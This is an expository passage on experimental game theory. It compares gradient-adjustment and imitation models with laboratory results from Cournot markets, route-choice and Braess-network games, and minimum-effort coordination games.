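Markets became more competitive when players could see their rivals' profits. All firms receive the same price, so as long as the price exceeds the unit cost, the firm that supplies the most earns the most. Players who copy that firm raise total supply towards 99. Copying the top earner lowers the potential, from 3920 at the equilibrium to 3675 when each firm supplies 24.75, whereas imitating the average raises it.

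Huck and colleagues also checked whether players moved in the direction that would have raised their payoff in the previous round. Each player chose only one quantity, so this direction is the sign of the payoff gradient, and the check is the study's closest approach to a direct test of gradient adjustment. In the first treatment, players who should have produced more did so 69% of the time, and those who should have produced less did so 55% of the time. When players could also see each rival's profit, these rates fell to 54% and 42%. Huck and colleagues took the rates as evidence against the rule. However, many of the players who didn't move in the predicted direction kept the same quantity, which may be sensible when the gain from changing it is tiny.

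Players who see only their own profit can't determine their payoff gradient directly. They can repeat a change that raised their profit and reverse one that lowered it, and about 80% of decisions across the treatments were consistent with this trial-and-error rule (counting decisions to leave supply unchanged). But the rule doesn't measure the payoff gradient when all the firms move together. At the equilibrium, each firm's gradient is zero, yet if all four cut supply by a small amount h, each one's profit rises by about 59h, so a firm following the rule would cut supply again. In simulations where everyone mostly followed the rule, average supply fell to about 14.4 per firm, close to the 12.4 that maximises joint profit. Human players with the same information supplied more than the equilibrium amount, so the rule doesn't explain how much they supplied, even though it fits most of their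 individual decisions.

### Firms with different costs

In *Adaptation and convergence of behavior in repeated experimental Cournot games*, Rassenti and colleagues (2000) studied markets with five sellers who knew only their own costs. With linear demand and constant unit costs, the potential is strictly concave even when sellers' costs differ, so the equilibrium is unique and globally stable under gradient adjustment.

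Average total output was again slightly above the equilibrium level. But output varied so much over time, and sellers differed so much, that Rassenti and colleagues rejected convergence to the equilibrium. Huck and colleagues suggest that the large cost differences may be responsible. The least efficient firm's cost parameter was nine times the most efficient firm's, and its equilibrium output was a little over half as large.

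Imitation would do more harm in such a market. Moving towards the average brings identical firms closer to their common equilibrium quantity, but it can pull firms with different equilibrium quantities away from their own. Experiments with identical firms may therefore make convergence look easier than it is.

*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (2021) found that market size alone did not affect average output, but that output varied more in smaller markets.

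### Twelve hundred rounds

Forty rounds may be too few to show where play ends up. Friedman and colleagues ran 1,200 four-second rounds, with 36 people in two-firm markets and 36 in three-firm markets. Players moved a slider and saw everyone's quantities and profits but didn't know the payoff function. They changed partners every 400 rounds.

With total supply X, the price was 120/X and each unit cost 10. Apart from a constant, a firm's payoff is therefore 10(12xᵢ/X − xᵢ), which is ten times the payoff in a lottery contest for a prize worth 12. Such a contest has an ordinal potential but no exact one. The game is strictly monotone, as we saw earlier for two bidders. This extends to three because, for a joint change z in the firms' quantities with sum Z,

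z·Jz = (120/X²)(2Z w·z − Z² − |z|²),

where w lists the firms' market shares. Every firm had to supply at least 0.1, so w is shorter than 1 and |w·z| is less than |z| for any non-zero z. The expression is therefore negative, and the equilibrium is globally stable under gradient adjustment.

Human players went straight past it.

| Median quantity per firm | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---:|---:|
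| Rounds 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
| Rounds 1–400 | 3.17 | 3.11 |
| Rounds 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| Rounds 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |
| *Nash equilibrium* | 3 | 2.67 |
| *Zero profit above cost* | 6 | 4 |
| *Highest joint profit* | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the first 50 rounds, players mainly copied whoever supplied the most, as in the shorter experiments. Later they mostly matched the others' average. They also tended to keep changing their supply in the same direction if that had raised their profit, and to reverse direction otherwise. Friedman and colleagues found no tendency towards best replies at any stage, and few players realised that at the Nash equilibrium their best reply was to stay there.

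In the two-firm markets, players who had reached high joint profits rarely changed their quantities, even though gradient adjustment would have changed them quickly. When both firms supply 0.1, each earns 69 points per round, and the payoff gradient is 290 points per unit. Either firm could earn about 109 points in a single round by raising its supply to 1.

Matching removes the temptation to supply more, because an increase is unprofitable if the rival quickly copies it. If both firms always supply the same quantity x, each earns 70 − 10x, which is highest when x is as small as possible. Most players knew they could gain in the short run by deviating, but in a typical pair cooperation collapsed only in the last few rounds before the partners changed.

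Gradient adjustment leaves out this kind of foresight, which makes it less plausible when the same two people play each other hundreds of times. Even in the four-firm markets, one player periodically raised output to 100 to push the others to cut theirs, then earned almost a monopolist's profit.

### Choosing a road

Larger groups make such tacit cooperation harder. In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) ran 12 sessions in which 18 people chose between a main road and a side road for 200 rounds. A trip took 6 + 2m on the main road and 12 + 3s on the side road, where m and s were the numbers of people on each. Each person's payoff was 40 minus their travel time.

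When 12 people take the main road and 6 the side road, both travel times are 30, and anyone who switches makes their own trip longer. The game has 18,564 equilibria of this kind, one for each group of six on the side road. If we treat the drivers as a large population and track only how many take each road, the potential is strictly concave and largest at the same 12–6 split. But if each driver chooses a probability of taking the main road, the potential is not jointly concave, and no equilibrium is globally stable.

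The average number of people on the side road was 5.98 when people saw only their own travel time and 6.06 when they saw the times on both roads. The number kept fluctuating until the end, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 in the first treatment and 1.7 in the second. On average, 4.8 people changed roads each round in the first treatment and 4.3 in the second, about a quarter of the group. Total payoff is 180 + 6d − 5d² when 6 + d people take the side road, so the fluctuations lowered the average payoff per person from 10, its value when d = 0, to about 9.1 in the first treatment and 9.2 in the second.

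Randomising doesn't explain this behaviour either. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player takes the main road with probability 58/85. That would produce about 7.8 road changes per round, 72% more than Selten and colleagues observed.

Gradient adjustment predicts that the total number of people on the main road will settle much sooner than individual choices do. If A is the expected number of other people on the main road, the expected advantage of taking it is 58 − 5A, and each person's probability of taking it changes at the rate (58 − 5A)/2. Near the mixed equilibrium, a deviation shared equally by all 18 people shrinks at a rate of 42.5. Differences between people that leave the total unchanged grow at a rate of 2.5, one-seventeenth as fast, as some people specialise in one road and some in the other.

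People showed some signs of sorting when they saw both travel times. Road changes became less frequent in all six of these sessions, and three people never left the main road. When people saw only their own travel time, road changes became less frequent in two sessions, became more frequent in two and showed no trend in the other two. In that treatment, people had to change roads to find out how long the other trip took.

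People also responded to their payoffs in different ways. Selten and colleagues classified 44% as "direct" responders, who tended to switch roads after a low payoff, and 14% as "contrary" responders, who tended to switch after a high one because they expected others to crowd onto the faster road. The rest fitted neither type. The swings would have been far larger if everyone had played their best reply at the same time. For example, if 13 people took the main road, each would have gained by switching, so all 13 would have left at once.

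Selten and colleagues fitted a reinforcement model in which simulated players chose among four strategies: always taking one road, always taking the other, and the two types of response. The probability of choosing each strategy was proportional to its accumulated payoffs. The model matched the observed ranges of six measures, but for only one of the 12,100 sets of starting values they tried. They didn't compare it with gradient adjustment or best reply.

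This model is closer to the replicator dynamic than to gradient adjustment. When payoffs are positive and the accumulated payoffs sum to T, the probability xⱼ of choosing strategy j changes on average by about xⱼ(uⱼ − ū)/T, where uⱼ is that strategy's expected payoff and ū is the player's average payoff. The steps shrink as T grows, so early experiences have lasting effects.

### The Braess paradox

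In some road networks, adding a road makes everyone's trip longer. Suppose a unit mass of drivers can take either of two routes. Each route has one street that always takes an hour and one that takes u hours when a mass u of drivers uses it. The drivers split equally, and every trip takes 1.5 hours. If a new link that takes no time connects the two streets whose delays depend on traffic, everyone uses both of those streets at the new equilibrium, and every trip takes 2 hours.

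If p and q are the shares of drivers who stay on the old routes, the potential after the link opens is

f = −½(1 − p)² − ½(1 − q)² − p − q.

This potential is strictly concave and is largest at p = q = 0. It rises from −1.25 to −1 as drivers abandon the old routes, even though their trips become longer.

Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, tested whether people would fall into this trap. In two experiments with different networks, fairly large groups chose routes repeatedly, with and without the added links. With the added links, players converged to the equilibrium routes as they gained experience, although their earnings fell sharply. Unlike Friedman and colleagues' pairs, they didn't reach a jointly better outcome.

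Gisches and Rapoport found that total route use in a Braess network converged to equilibrium whether players saw everyone's choices and payoffs or only their own payoff. In a more complex network, *Route vs. Segment* compared players who received information along the way with those who did not. Traffic converged quickly in both conditions. Players without the information switched routes more often, but their extra switches cancelled out and left total traffic almost unchanged. A learning model that combined inertia with regret minimisation accounted for these results.

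### Coordinating on effort

In a minimum-effort game, the group's output depends on the lowest effort any member makes. Suppose player i chooses effort xᵢ and receives a·min(x) − bxᵢ, where 0 < b < a. Any outcome in which all players choose the same effort is a Nash equilibrium, because one player's extra effort would be wasted and working less would lower the minimum.

The potential is P = a·min(x) − bΣᵢxᵢ. When all n players choose effort e, it equals (a − nb)e, so it is largest at the highest effort if n < a/b and at the lowest if n > a/b. Monderer and Shapley proposed using the maximiser of the potential to predict play in this kind of game.

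P is jointly concave, but most of the equilibria don't maximise it. The earlier stability theorem doesn't apply because P has a kink wherever players tie for the lowest effort, and the payoff gradient is undefined there. Away from ties, the player with the lowest effort raises it at speed a − b while the others reduce theirs at speed b, so their efforts soon meet. If the n players then take turns being slightly lowest, each is lowest 1/n of the time, and everyone's effort changes at an average speed of a/n − b. With a = 3 and b = 1, efforts rise at speed 1/2 when there are two players and fall at the same speed when there are six. Gradient adjustment, extended in this way, therefore leads to the maximiser of the potential.

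The number of rounds also seems to matter in the laboratory. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's 1990 coordination experiments were short, and Selten and colleagues contrast such experiments with a 100-round study by Berninghaus and Erhart from 2001. In the longer games, play converged to the best equilibrium instead of the worst. The potential depends on a, b and the size of the group but not on the number of rounds, so it can't explain a reversal that comes from longer play alone.
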